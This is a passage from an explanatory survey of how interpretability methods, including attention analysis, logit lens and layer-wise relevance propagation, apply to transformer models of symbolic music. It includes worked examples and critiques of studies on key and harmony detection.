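# Interpretability methods for attention-based models of music and other non-language data

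## How a music model reads a score, and what explaining it means

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Most of this work concerns language models, but transformers, the type of network behind those models, also write melodies, label chords, play board games and model proteins. Music is a useful test case because researchers can compare a model's internal workings with centuries of written theory about how music is structured. The music models discussed here mostly handle symbolic music, the notes and signs in a printed score or a MIDI file (the format electronic instruments use to exchange note events), rather than recorded sound.

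A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, each from a fixed list, so someone first has to decide how to turn the written score into such a sequence.

### Four ways to write down one bar

A four-beat bar at 120 beats per minute holds three notes: middle C for one beat, the E above it for one beat, and the G above that for two. The table shows this bar in four common schemes.

| Scheme | The bar as tokens | Tokens |
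|---|---|---|
| MIDI-like events | note-on 60, velocity 64, wait 500 ms, note-off 60; note-on 64, velocity 64, wait 500 ms, note-off 64; note-on 67, velocity 64, wait 1000 ms, note-off 67 | 12 |
| REMI | bar; position 0, pitch 60, velocity 64, duration 4; position 4, pitch 64, velocity 64, duration 4; position 8, pitch 67, velocity 64, duration 8 | 13 |
| ABC text | C, E, G, 2, bar line (after a header with the metre, the unit of length and the key) | 5 |
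| Time slices, one per sixteenth note | C4, hold, hold, hold, E4, hold, hold, hold, G4, then seven holds | 16 |

The numbers 60, 64 and 67 are the MIDI numbers for the three pitches, counted in semitones. Velocity is how hard the player strikes the key. REMI measures positions and durations in sixteenth notes.

Le's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Lille, *Modeling Symbolic Music with Natural Language Processing Approaches*, divides tokenization schemes into event-based and time-slice schemes. Event-based schemes produce a token whenever something happens, while time-slice schemes produce one at regular time intervals.

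MIDI-like events record every hesitation and change of loudness in a performance, but no token marks a bar line or a beat. If a model trained on them tracks the metre, it must have inferred it from timings in milliseconds. Note length is also implicit, as the time between a note's note-on and note-off tokens, which can be far apart in the sequence in dense piano music.

REMI (short for "revamped MIDI-derived events") puts the bar and the position within it into the sequence and measures duration in musical time. Le reports that this seems to make generated rhythm more consistent, but it loses the performer's small deviations from the grid. Like the MIDI-like scheme, REMI also merges C sharp with D flat because they have the same MIDI number. The two notes sound alike on a piano but have different harmonic functions.

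ABC is a text format for tunes, which makes it convenient for language models because they can read it character by character. ChatMusician, a chatbot that writes music, works this way. ABC keeps the spelling of notes, so C sharp and D flat stay distinct. It also states the key in the header, so a researcher who finds a representation of the key inside an ABC model has to check whether the model inferred it or copied it from the header. ABC began as a format for single melodies, so music with several voices needs extra conventions to align them.

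Time slices handle simultaneous notes best, because a slice can hold a whole chord, but they can make a long note and a quickly repeated one look identical. DeepBach, a generator of four-part chorales, avoids this with a hold sign like the one in the table, as shown in an excerpt reproduced by Le. Slices also suit the analysis of harmony, because a long note's role can change as the chords beneath it change, so the note may need several labels. Le's own harmony model reads 512 slices at a time, each a thirty-second note long, or sixteen bars of four beats in total.

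When C, E and G sound together, an event-based scheme must still put them in some order, although the music has none. Le calls this artificial sequentiality. Some schemes reduce it by combining a note's attributes into one composite token. Octuple, for example, combines eight: time signature, tempo, bar, position, instrument, pitch, duration and velocity. Even then, the notes of a chord are still listed one after another. Music for several instruments can be encoded one part at a time, which favours melodic patterns, or beat by beat across all parts, which favours harmonic ones. A pattern that a researcher finds inside a model may therefore come from the way the music was tokenized rather than from the music itself.

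### Inside the transformer

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in Le's harmony model), and mixes in a code for the token's position, because the attention step described below ignores order on its own. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

x ← x + attention(x)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Layers add to it without replacing it, so information from an early layer can still be available to a late one.

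Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another determine, by how well they match, how much the first position draws from the second. The value is the content that gets copied. (A key in this sense has nothing to do with the key of a piece.) With all the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the formula is

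Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector. QKᵀ holds a matching score for every pair of positions. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score in a row and divides each result by the row's total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Without the division by √d, large scores would push almost all the weight onto one position. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain that the gradients, which are used to adjust the matrices during training, would then shrink almost to zero.

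We can work this through by hand using the three notes of the example bar, with each note as one token and d set to 4. The numbers are invented, but in a real model they would come from the learned matrices.

- The query at G is (2, 0, 1, 1). The keys are (2, 1, 0, 0) for C, (0, 1, 1, 1) for E and (0, 2, 1, −1) for G.
- Multiplying the query with each key entry by entry and adding up gives the scores 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 leaves 2, 1 and 0.
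- The powers of e are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, with a total of 11.107. The attention weights are therefore 0.665 for C, 0.245 for E and 0.090 for G.
- Let the values be (10, 0) for C, (0, 10) for E and (5, 5) for G. The weighted sum is (7.1, 2.9).

So the head's mixture is mostly C's content, and another learned matrix converts it into a vector that is added to the one at G. Later layers can now detect from the vector at G alone that a C came two notes before, which is some evidence that the bar outlines a C major chord.

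A layer joins the outputs of all its heads and multiplies the result by an output matrix before adding it to the residual stream. In a model with 768 dimensions and twelve heads, each head works in 64 dimensions. Le's harmony model has twelve layers of twelve heads, or 144 heads in total. Kadem and Zheng stress that this arrangement lets a researcher switch off a single head and leave the rest running.

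The other part of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. Many neurons respond to more than one concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores far more concepts than it has neurons by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Many methods therefore look for features, meaning directions in the internal space that each stand for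 one concept, instead of inspecting individual neurons.

Models that generate music, such as the Music Transformer of 2019, predict the next token. During training, a mask keeps them from using the answer by setting the attention score for every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Suppose the scaled scores at E are 1 for C, 1 for E itself and 3 for G, which comes later. With the mask, C and E get weights of 0.5 each. Without it, G gets 0.787 and the other two get 0.107 each. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a probability for every token on the list.

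An encoder has no such mask, so it can use the whole passage at once, which suits labelling. MusicBERT was trained to fill in hidden parts of scores, and other researchers later trained it further to name chords. In a next-token model, the internal state at a chord can reflect only what came before, so any sign of the next chord is a prediction, whereas an encoder may identify a chord simply from the one that follows it.

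### The harmony that researchers test for

Western tonal music organises its notes around a home note, the tonic. A key consists of the tonic and a scale built on it. C major uses C, D, E, F, G, A and B, and musicians number these scale degrees 1 to 7. The fifth degree, G, is the dominant.

Stacking every other note of a scale produces a chord. Analysts label each chord with a Roman numeral for the scale degree it is built on, using capitals for major chords and lowercase for minor ones. In C major, I is C–E–G and V is G–B–D. The same chord has different numerals in different keys. C–E–G is I in C major, IV in G major and V in F major, so a model must use the surrounding music to label it correctly.

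The V chord creates tension and the I chord resolves it. A chord pattern that closes a phrase in this way is a cadence, and V followed by I, with each chord's root as its lowest note, is a perfect cadence. Le quotes a textbook whose definitions are circular, since it defines a phrase as a unit ending in a cadence and a cadence as what marks the end of a phrase.

Pieces also change key along the way, which musicians call modulation. The local key is the one in force at a given moment. C major and G major differ in a single note (F against F sharp), so the bars around a modulation often fit both. Two other relationships are important for testing models:

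- Relative keys share a key signature. C major and A minor have the same seven notes and differ in which one is home.
- Parallel keys share a tonic. C major and C minor have the same home but differ in three notes of the basic scale.

A model that only counted which pitches occur would easily separate C major from C minor. It would have much more trouble separating C major from A minor, which share most of their pitches, although the G sharp that often appears in A minor would help. The keys a model confuses are therefore evidence about whether it relies on pitch counts.

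Automatic analysis of this kind is a standard task. Le's encoder, trained and tested on separate parts of a collection of 596 pieces (mostly for solo piano), makes fourteen predictions for every time slice. It predicts the local key correctly 81.7% of the time, from 38 possible labels, and the chord's degree 84.3% of the time, from 22. This is accurate enough to make it worth asking how the encoder does it.

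### Where music differs from text

Nearly all methods for interpreting transformers come from research on language, and some of their assumptions do not hold for music. Polyphony is the most obvious problem. A piano piece may have four or more notes sounding at once, and text, as a single stream of words, has nothing that corresponds to the harmony between them. Each note also needs several tokens, so a single musical phrase can run to thousands of tokens, compared with around a dozen words in a typical sentence.

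Music also differs from text in how it uses time. Two melodies with the same pitches but different rhythms are different melodies, while a speech has the same transcript whether the speaker talks quickly or slowly. Notes sit on a regular grid of strong and weak beats, which produces very neat patterns inside models. A head that always attends to the position exactly one bar back may be responding only to timing.

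Music repeats itself far more than prose does, and some models are designed to use this. Museformer, for example, gives full attention to the bars that are likely to recur and uses only a summary of the others. Repetition mostly makes interpretation harder, because a model can predict many notes correctly by copying from a few bars earlier, with no grasp of harmony. A researcher who wants to show that a model has learned harmony has to rule out copying. A related problem arose in training MusicBERT. A single hidden token could often be inferred from its neighbours, so the training method hid one type of information across an entire bar.

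Notes also lack the dictionary meanings that words have. The note G is the tonic in G major and the dominant in C major, and elsewhere it may only be a passing note. Words depend on context too (Le's example is "key", which can open a door or belong to a piano), but speakers share a list of each word's possible senses. A study that Le cites suggests that single notes may not be the right units to compare with words, because Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies, appears in music when the "word" is a combination of notes and chords, not one note.

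A researcher who finds an unknown feature in a language model can read the sentences that activate it most. With a music model, someone has to listen to the passages or analyse them, and trained musicians may reasonably disagree about what the passages have in common.

### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a model labels a bar as G major. Bereska and Gavves sort the ways of asking why into four kinds.

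Behavioural interpretability treats the model as a black box. A researcher might change the bar's one F sharp to F natural and see whether the label changes. This works on any model, including one whose internals are secret, but doesn't show what happens between input and output.

Attributional interpretability divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input, usually using gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part. This gives each note a number for how much it mattered, but doesn't show what the model did with it.

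Concept-based interpretability looks for a concept people already have, such as "G major", in a model's internal states. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on those states. If the probe succeeds, the states contain information about the concept, but the model may not use it.

Mechanistic interpretability works from the bottom up. It tries to find the heads, neurons and directions that carry information about the F sharp to the point where the model determines the key, and to establish cause and effect at each step. A circuit is a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour.

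The borders are not firm, and some works use "mechanistic" more broadly than others. Le applies it to any study of a model's inner workings, including studies of where attention goes. Kadem and Zheng count looking at attention weights as after-the-fact explanation, which is useful for forming hypotheses but not mechanistic until someone intervenes on the heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also requires a mechanistic analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims through interventions. By this definition, a probe alone is not mechanistic, but it can become so if the researcher uses the direction it found to change what the model does.

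The stricter usage suits music better. Keys, chords, metre and repetition are correlated in real pieces, so a feature inside a model will almost always correlate with some concept from music theory, and only an intervention can separate what the model uses from what merely correlates with it. Barez and colleagues warn that even an intervention that changes the behaviour is much weaker evidence than a precise account of the mechanism. For example, altering a model's internal state until the music turns from major to minor does not show how the model normally chooses between the two.

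### What an explanation of a music model is for

Researchers open up these models for at least four reasons, and an explanation that serves one of them may be useless for another.

One reason to explain a model is to check how it reaches its answers. Two models can give identical answers on a test while one relies on valid patterns and the other on a shortcut. For example, many pieces end on their tonic, so a model could name the key of a whole piece fairly well from the final bass note. It would fail on an extract that stops in the middle, but its accuracy on complete pieces would not reveal this.

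Another goal is control. A composer may want the same melody in a darker mood, or an accompaniment that stays simple, and changing the model's internal state directly might achieve what a written prompt cannot. Control does not strictly require understanding, since an intervention can work before anyone knows why. Conversely, Barez and colleagues point out that locating a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

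A more ambitious hope is to learn about music from the model. Barez and colleagues mention chess and Go, where a trained model may have found solutions its developers did not anticipate, and where interpretability could extract that knowledge. Kadem and Zheng also list discovering new knowledge among the field's aims, for cases where AI outperforms people. This is harder in music. A new chess idea can be tested by playing games, but there is no comparable test for a new regularity in how a model treats Schubert's harmony. Musicologists would have to judge whether it is a discovery about Schubert or an oddity of the training data.

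The last goal is to give users grounds for trust. Le argues that musicians will more readily trust and work with models whose feedback is interpretable and agrees with established theory or practice. Only studies of people can settle that claim. There is also a risk that a misleading explanation will lead users to trust a model. Kadem and Zheng distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to the reader, from faithful ones, which describe what the model really computes, and credit the distinction to a 2019 paper by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Neither property implies the other. For example, a harmony teacher might trust a model because a display appears to show it attending from each tonic chord to the dominant before it, but that trust has no basis if the prediction in fact depends on something else.

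## What attention heads look at and which heads a prediction depends on

Attention weights are easy to display because a transformer already computes them as it runs. A program can draw them as lines between the notes of a score. Early work on music transformers mostly drew such pictures for a few chosen passages. Later studies tried to summarise the weights over whole collections.

### Attention over whole collections

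Keller, Loiseau and Bigo (2021), in *What Musical Knowledge Does Self-Attention Learn?*, trained a version of the Music Transformer on MAESTRO, a collection of 1,276 piano performances, using MIDI-like tokens. Their network had six layers with four heads each and, unlike a masked next-token model, could attend to later tokens. For each passage, they averaged the four attention matrices of the last layer and used these averaged weights, without the notes, as the input to a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

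The classifier could tell two composers apart when their styles differed enough. Composers born far apart, such as Bach and Chopin (125 years), were easier to distinguish than near contemporaries such as Haydn and Mozart, and longer passages generally helped. But the attention weights depend on the notes, so any difference between Bach's and Chopin's scores, such as note density, will affect the weights to some extent. The study lacks a comparison with a classifier trained on the tokens themselves, which would show whether attention adds anything.

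Cadences were harder. From 24 Bach fugues with annotated cadences, the researchers cut 3,864 passages of 64 tokens, a third of which contained a cadence. They tested the classifier on each fugue after training it on the others. It reached an F1 score of 0.458, against 0.315 for random guessing. F1 combines precision P (the share of reported cadences that are real) with recall R (the share of real cadences that the classifier reports):

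F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Keller and colleagues take the result as a sign that attention encodes something about cadences, but the baseline is too easy to beat. A score of 0.315 is about what random guessing would get if F1 covers the cadence class alone. Labeling every example "cadence" would then give a precision of one third and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.5, which is higher than the classifier's.

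They also measured how far attention reaches by averaging the attention matrices of 1,000 passages per composer, counting one token as attending to another when the weight exceeded 0.04, and recording the distance between the two. That distance rarely exceeded five tokens. Attention leaned towards the recent past for Bach, Haydn, Mozart and Schubert, and towards the near future for Chopin and Debussy, which the researchers tentatively connect with a break from the classical style. But five MIDI-like tokens are barely more than one note, so the difference could come from how velocity and timing tokens follow one another. In one bar of a Bach fugue, they did find strong attention at a cadence and at the points that prepare it.

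Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multitrack Music Transformer*, asked which relationships between notes attract attention. Their model, with six layers of eight heads, learned from a collection of 5,743 orchestral pieces. It reads and writes a whole note at each step, so every weight connects two notes and not two fragments of notes. For a property such as pitch or beat, they computed how much attention goes to earlier notes that differ from the current one by k:

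γ(k) = attention to earlier notes that differ by k / attention to all earlier notes

Common differences will score high on this measure whatever the model does. They therefore subtracted the share of such pairs in the music, and called the result the mean relative attention gain:

gain(k) = γ(k) − (pairs of notes that differ by k / all pairs of notes)

If 10% of all pairs lie four beats apart and these pairs receive 16% of the attention, the gain at four beats is 0.06.

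Dong and colleagues computed the gain for the last layer on 100 test samples. Two heads concentrated on nearby beats, and the others attended further back. Several heads gave extra weight to notes 4, 8, 12 or 16 beats earlier. Notes attended most to other notes at the same position within a beat, whether on the beat or off it. The model also attended more to notes up to an octave above the current one and to notes that form a consonant interval with it, such as a fourth, a fifth or an octave.

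This is much better evidence than a single picture, but the correction is imperfect. Even a head that divides its attention equally among the earlier notes would show a positive gain for nearby beats. For example, if three notes are one beat apart, the second gives all of its attention to the first, and the third gives half to each of the other two. Notes one beat back therefore receive 1.5 of the 2 units of attention, or 75%, although they make up only two of the three pairs, or 67%. This bias doesn't explain the peaks at multiples of four beats, for which metre is the obvious explanation. The preference for consonance is harder to interpret because neighbouring notes in a tonal piece mostly belong to the same chord, so a head that simply attends more to recent notes will also attend more to consonant ones.

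### Le's harmony model, layer by layer

Le takes a similar approach to the 144-head encoder that labels harmony. Le chooses a quantity inside the model, divides the music into groups by a musical characteristic, and compares the quantity between the groups. This method is designed to find correlations. Le describes the work as ongoing and incomplete.

Le's model is much larger than it needs to be to identify the local key. It has 94.9 million parameters and is correct 81.7% of the time, while AugmentedNet, a convolutional network with about 105,000 parameters, is correct 82.2% of the time on the same test pieces. (Le's model is far better at identifying the chord's degree, with 84.3% accuracy against 67.0%.) Because Le's model has about 900 times as many parameters as finding the key requires, many of its heads may well do the same work, which matters for any claim that a particular head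 is responsible.

Le first checked how deep in the network the answer forms, using the logit lens. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible answer before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The lens takes the internal state h after layer i and multiplies it by the model's final output matrix, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

logits at layer i = W_out · h_i

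If the state after layer 4 already gives G major the highest score, the model has in some sense arrived at G major by then.

Le applied the lens to the local key in both this model and RNBert, a version of MusicBERT that another researcher fine-tuned on chord labels. In RNBert, only the last three layers reflected the final answer. In Le's model, the answer built up more evenly through all twelve layers, so Le studied all of them. Le judged this by eye from a plot and ran no quantitative test. The RNBert result was also nearly inevitable, because its developer froze every layer except the last three during fine-tuning, so the earlier layers never adapted to the output matrix that the lens applies to them. Those layers could still encode the key in a form that this matrix does not decode.

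For attention itself, Le defines an attention span. The weights in a sequence of 512 thirty-second notes are individually tiny, so Le first adds them up in blocks of eight by eight. Each number in the resulting 64 × 64 matrix is the attention that one quarter-note beat gives to another. Every row now adds up to 8, and evenly spread attention would put 0.125 in each cell. Le counts a cell only if it reaches a threshold of 0.8, more than six times that level, so a beat can have at most ten such partners. For each of these cells Le records a signed distance:

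span(i, j) = i − j, if a(i, j) ≥ 0.8

Here a(i, j) is the attention from beat i to beat j. For each head, Le measures the width of the distribution of distances at half its height, separately on each side of zero.

The average width shrinks from the first layers to the last, but stays constant in an untrained copy of the model, so training produced the pattern. Le concludes that each state in the deeper layers already summarises a long stretch of music, which leaves little need to look far away. That is reasonable, but the spans alone don't establish it, because deep layers that did purely local work would also have narrow spans. Attention doesn't narrow with depth in all music transformers. *Emergent musical properties of a transformer under contrastive self-supervised learning* (2025) reports that in a model that processes recorded sound, attention stays close to each position in shallow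 layers and spreads over the whole excerpt in deep ones, though its evidence comes from only three layers and one four-second sample.

Le also finds that the early layers attend more to the future than to the past, and relates this to the way tonal harmony builds tension towards a resolution. Le compares the 50 sequences with the most varied chords to the 50 with the least varied, and finds that attention favours the future more strongly in the more varied sequences. Le suggests that in some of these, the model may be attending to the key the music will modulate to.

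Both claims depend on whether positive distances point to the past or the future, and the thesis is inconsistent about this. If beat 10 attends to beat 4, the formula gives 10 − 4 = +6, so positive distances point to the past, but the accompanying text assigns them to the future. Perhaps Le's program computes j − i and the formula is a slip, in which case the findings stand. If the program follows the formula, the labels are reversed and the early layers attend mostly to what came before. That would be just as easy to explain, since the preceding bars establish a key. Keller and colleagues also use i − j and do not state which sign they read as the past, so their contrast between Bach and Debussy is uncertain for the same reason.

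### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even if the signs are right, attention weights may not explain a model's predictions, and language researchers have argued about this since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested this on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top.

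Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the correlation between the ranking of words by attention and their ranking by gradients was about 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they often found very different ones. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste", which looks like a good explanation, but moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction. When a model detected diabetes in a hospital record, however, a few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them did change the answer.

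A simpler network that processed each word in isolation gave a correlation of about 0.67 on the same reviews. This suggests that the mismatch arises because a recurrent network's state at "was" contains information from the words around it, so attending to "was" can still pick up "waste". Transformers have the same property after the first layer. When a head in layer 11 of Le's model attends to a particular beat, the vector it reads may summarise several bars, so the attention weight alone can't identify which notes mattered.

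Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's search had too much freedom. It chose new weights separately for each text, disconnected from the part of the network that normally computes them, so a trained model might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while attending elsewhere. They succeeded, but on most of the datasets the attention could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting the predictions.

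They then tested the alternative weights by forcing a simple network that sees each word in isolation to use weights taken from another model. On film reviews, the network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from the model trained to differ. The original weights contained information about which words matter that the alternatives mostly lacked.

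Their simplest check was to retrain the model with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Learned attention weights cannot explain much in a model that does almost as well without them. None of the three music studies includes this check.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should discourage anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention, but maintain that attention can still provide a plausible one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must state whether they are evaluating faithfulness or plausibility, and that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people can only judge whether an explanation convinces them. They also expect no method to be perfectly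 faithful, and recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

Dong and colleagues observe that the attention they measured generally complies with music theory. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this agreement makes the attention patterns plausible but is not evidence that the model depends on them. A test of faithfulness would check whether removing what the explanation marks as important changes the output, and whether removing what it marks as unimportant leaves the output the same.

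The original dispute concerned recurrent networks, but a similar problem occurs in transformers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model told not to use a certain word. Attention to the forbidden word within the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. Attention weights determine which tokens information can flow from, but these averages were too similar to show whether the model had followed the instruction.

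### Tracing a score back through the network

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to track indirect routes, such as a note that reaches the output through a later chord. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the residual stream passing through unchanged, and then multiplying the results together. The method leaves out the values that the heads copy and everything the MLPs do.

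Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) includes them. It starts with the model's score for one answer and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed. If a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_ik its weight to neuron k in the next layer, the basic rule is

R_i = Σ_k [ a_i w_ik / Σ_j a_j w_jk ] R_k

The fraction is neuron i's share of everything that flowed into k, and R_k is the relevance that k has already received.

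Suppose a small network gives G major a score of 10, and that this score comes from two neurons. The first has activation 2 and weight 4, so it contributed 8. The second has activation 1 and weight 2, so it contributed 2. These are their relevances. Now go back one more layer:

- The first neuron's activation of 2 came from an F sharp (1.5) and a G (0.5). The F sharp takes three quarters of its relevance, which is 6, and the G takes 2.
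- The second neuron's activation of 1 came from the F sharp (0.25) and the G (0.75). They take 0.5 and 1.5.

The F sharp ends up with 6.5 and the G with 3.5, so the total is still 10. The method is based on this conservation. Contributions can also be negative, and when they almost cancel, dividing by their sum produces very large relevances. If a neuron receives 5 and −4.9, the divisor is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 becomes 50 and −49. Practical versions limit this by adding a small number ε to the size of the divisor.

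LRP needs more rules for transformers because attention multiplies the weights by the values, and both depend on the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions also skipped parts of the MLPs. One variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all relevance to the values. AttnLRP, the extension that Le uses, splits relevance equally between the values and the weights, then sends the weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

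The example bar with C, E and G shows what this does. The attention weights at G were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the first entries of the three values were 10, 0 and 5, which made the first entry of the output 7.1. Let its relevance also be 7.1. C contributed 6.65 of this, E nothing and G 0.45. Half of each goes to the attention weights, which therefore receive 3.33, 0 and 0.23. The softmax rule is

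R(score) = score × [ R(weight) − weight × sum of all R(weight) ]

The scaled scores were 2, 1 and 0, so their relevances are 1.93, −0.87 and 0. The match with C counts in favour of the output, while the match with E counts against it because E has a value of 0 here and takes attention away from C. G's relevance is 0 only because its score was 0.

These three numbers add up to 1.06, although the relevance going in was about 3.55. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules as conserving relevance locally, but the softmax step does not conserve it for this bar. The rule replaces a curved function with a straight line and leaves out the difference between them.

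You et al. found a more basic problem, which is that splitting relevance in half at each multiplication can give different explanations for the same function. For example, a network might multiply three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs get relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out, which removes each input in turn and measures the change in the output, gives 24 for all three in both cases.

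They also compared the variants on BERT, a language encoder of the same general design as Le's model. CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, especially when they ignored the softmax function in the middle and late layers. AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete inputs in order of their relevance. A relevance score is thus an approximation whose quality depends on the test used, and nobody has measured that quality on a harmony model.

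### Do the same heads matter in the same key?

Relevance propagation can also score whole heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) introduced this for machine translation. The method stops the backward pass at the layer of interest and sums the relevances of each head's neurons to get one score per head. Le's model has 144 heads, so each prediction gets 144 scores, which Le calls an LRP map.

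There is some reason to expect attention heads in music models to specialise. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (2026) cites earlier work that probed the heads of MusicGen, a model that generates audio, on several tasks including key detection. That work found some musical concepts in only a small subset of the heads.

Le trained a version of the harmony model on local key alone, which it identifies correctly 79.5% of the time. Le then tested the hypothesis that two moments in the same key have more similar LRP maps than two moments in different keys. Each map is a list of 144 numbers, and Le measured the Euclidean distance between maps. The 100 sequences of 512 time slices gave about 13 million pairs, which Le sorted into same-key and different-key pairs.

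To compare the two sets of distances, Le used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD = [ KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M) ] / 2

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. JSD is zero for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap at all. As a baseline Le assigned random keys to the sections of each sequence, keeping their lengths. This is a sensible control, because neighbouring slices probably have similar maps whatever the key, and long sections put many neighbours in the same group.

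The last column of the table gives the difference between the average distances of the two groups, in standard deviations.

| Model | Pairs compared | Grouped by | JSD, true labels | JSD, random labels | Difference in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on local key | Slices, same sequence | Local key | 0.156 | 0.027 | 0.982 |
| Trained on local key | Bars, same sequence | Local key | 0.132 | 0.009 | 0.896 |
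| Trained on local key | Bars, same sequence | Roman numeral | 0.071 | 0.005 | 0.661 |
| Trained on local key | Bars, same sequence | Chord quality | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.415 |
| Trained on local key | Bars, same sequence | Inversion | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.166 |
| Trained on local key | Bars, same sequence | Rhythmic activity | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.127 |
| Trained on local key | Bars, any sequence | Local key | 0.062 | 0.00008 | 0.511 |
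| Only pre-trained | Bars, same sequence | Local key | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.077 |
| Only pre-trained | Bars, any sequence | Local key | 0.006 | 0.00003 | 0.091 |

For slices in the same sequence, the average distance was 10.2 within a key and 18.6 between keys. The divergence of 0.156 is well above the random value of 0.027 but far below the maximum, and Le points out that some same-key pairs are further apart than some different-key pairs. The effect weakens when the bars can come from different sequences. Le suspects that texture, which stays fairly constant within a sequence, then starts to influence the maps. In a two-dimensional plot, bars in the same key tended to cluster, but the clusters showed no recognisable musical order such as the circle of fifths, in which neighbouring keys differ by one sharp or flat.

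Chord quality (whether a chord is major, minor or of another type) has a much smaller effect than key, and inversion (which of the chord's notes is lowest) has almost none. Le interprets the ranking as evidence that a model trained only on keys also represents lower-level harmony, with the features least useful for finding the key represented least. The ranking could also arise because the labels overlap. Two bars that both contain the minor tonic chord must both be in minor keys, so they are more likely than average to share a key. Sorting bars by Roman numeral therefore partly sorts them by key. Comparing only bars in the same key would distinguish the two explanations.

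Le traces each map back from the model's score for the slice's labeled key, such as the G major score for a slice in G major. Only slices with the same label start from the same row of the output matrix, so some of the distance between two keys would appear even if every head behaved identically in both. The random baseline does not remove this distance if it only regroups maps computed from the true labels. A better control would trace the score for one fixed key from every slice.

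Le's measure also does not identify individual heads. It reduces the difference between two maps to a single distance, so the experiment can suggest only that some heads matter more in G major than in C major.

### Rewriting a modulation

The most musical of Le's experiments concerns a few bars of John Rutter's choral piece *For the Beauty of the Earth*, where the music moves from B flat major to G major. The model identifies both keys, and the LRP maps change clearly at the modulation. Le then edited the passage to find out what causes the change:

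- Changing every B and E in the new section to B flat and E flat, as the old key signature requires, made the model hear a move to G minor. G minor and B flat major are relative keys, so this is a sensible answer.
- Transposing the whole new section to B flat major removed the modulation. The model predicted B flat major throughout, but the maps still differed around the old turning point.
- Le suspected the remaining F sharp, which leads strongly to G, and changed it to F natural. The disturbance stayed.
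- Rewriting the whole preparation, a ii–V–I progression leading to G major, finally made it disappear.

Le concludes that the head relevances capture the cadential preparation of a modulation, even when the predicted key does not change. If that is right, the maps show something the model's answers do not, namely that the passage sets up a key that never arrives. This pattern also cannot result from comparing different answers, since the model predicts B flat major throughout.

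The evidence is one passage, which Le judged by looking at a coloured matrix of distances. The last edit also changed many more notes than the F sharp did, and Le did not compare it with an equally large edit that left the preparation intact. The distance between maps could also have grown while the same heads contributed in the same proportions. Relevance begins with the model's score, so a lower score for B flat major would tend to shrink all 144 numbers together, and one would expect a ii–V–I in G major to lower that score. Le does not report rescaling the maps. Dividing each one by its total would show whether the balance between heads shifts.

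### A model that was never taught keys

Le also looked for musical keys in a model trained only to fill in hidden time slices. The model had the same general architecture and was trained on about 14,500 piano pieces, including pop covers and classical and romantic works. People often suggest, by analogy with language, that harmony is a kind of grammar that a model learns from the notes alone. If so, the relevant heads should still differ between keys.

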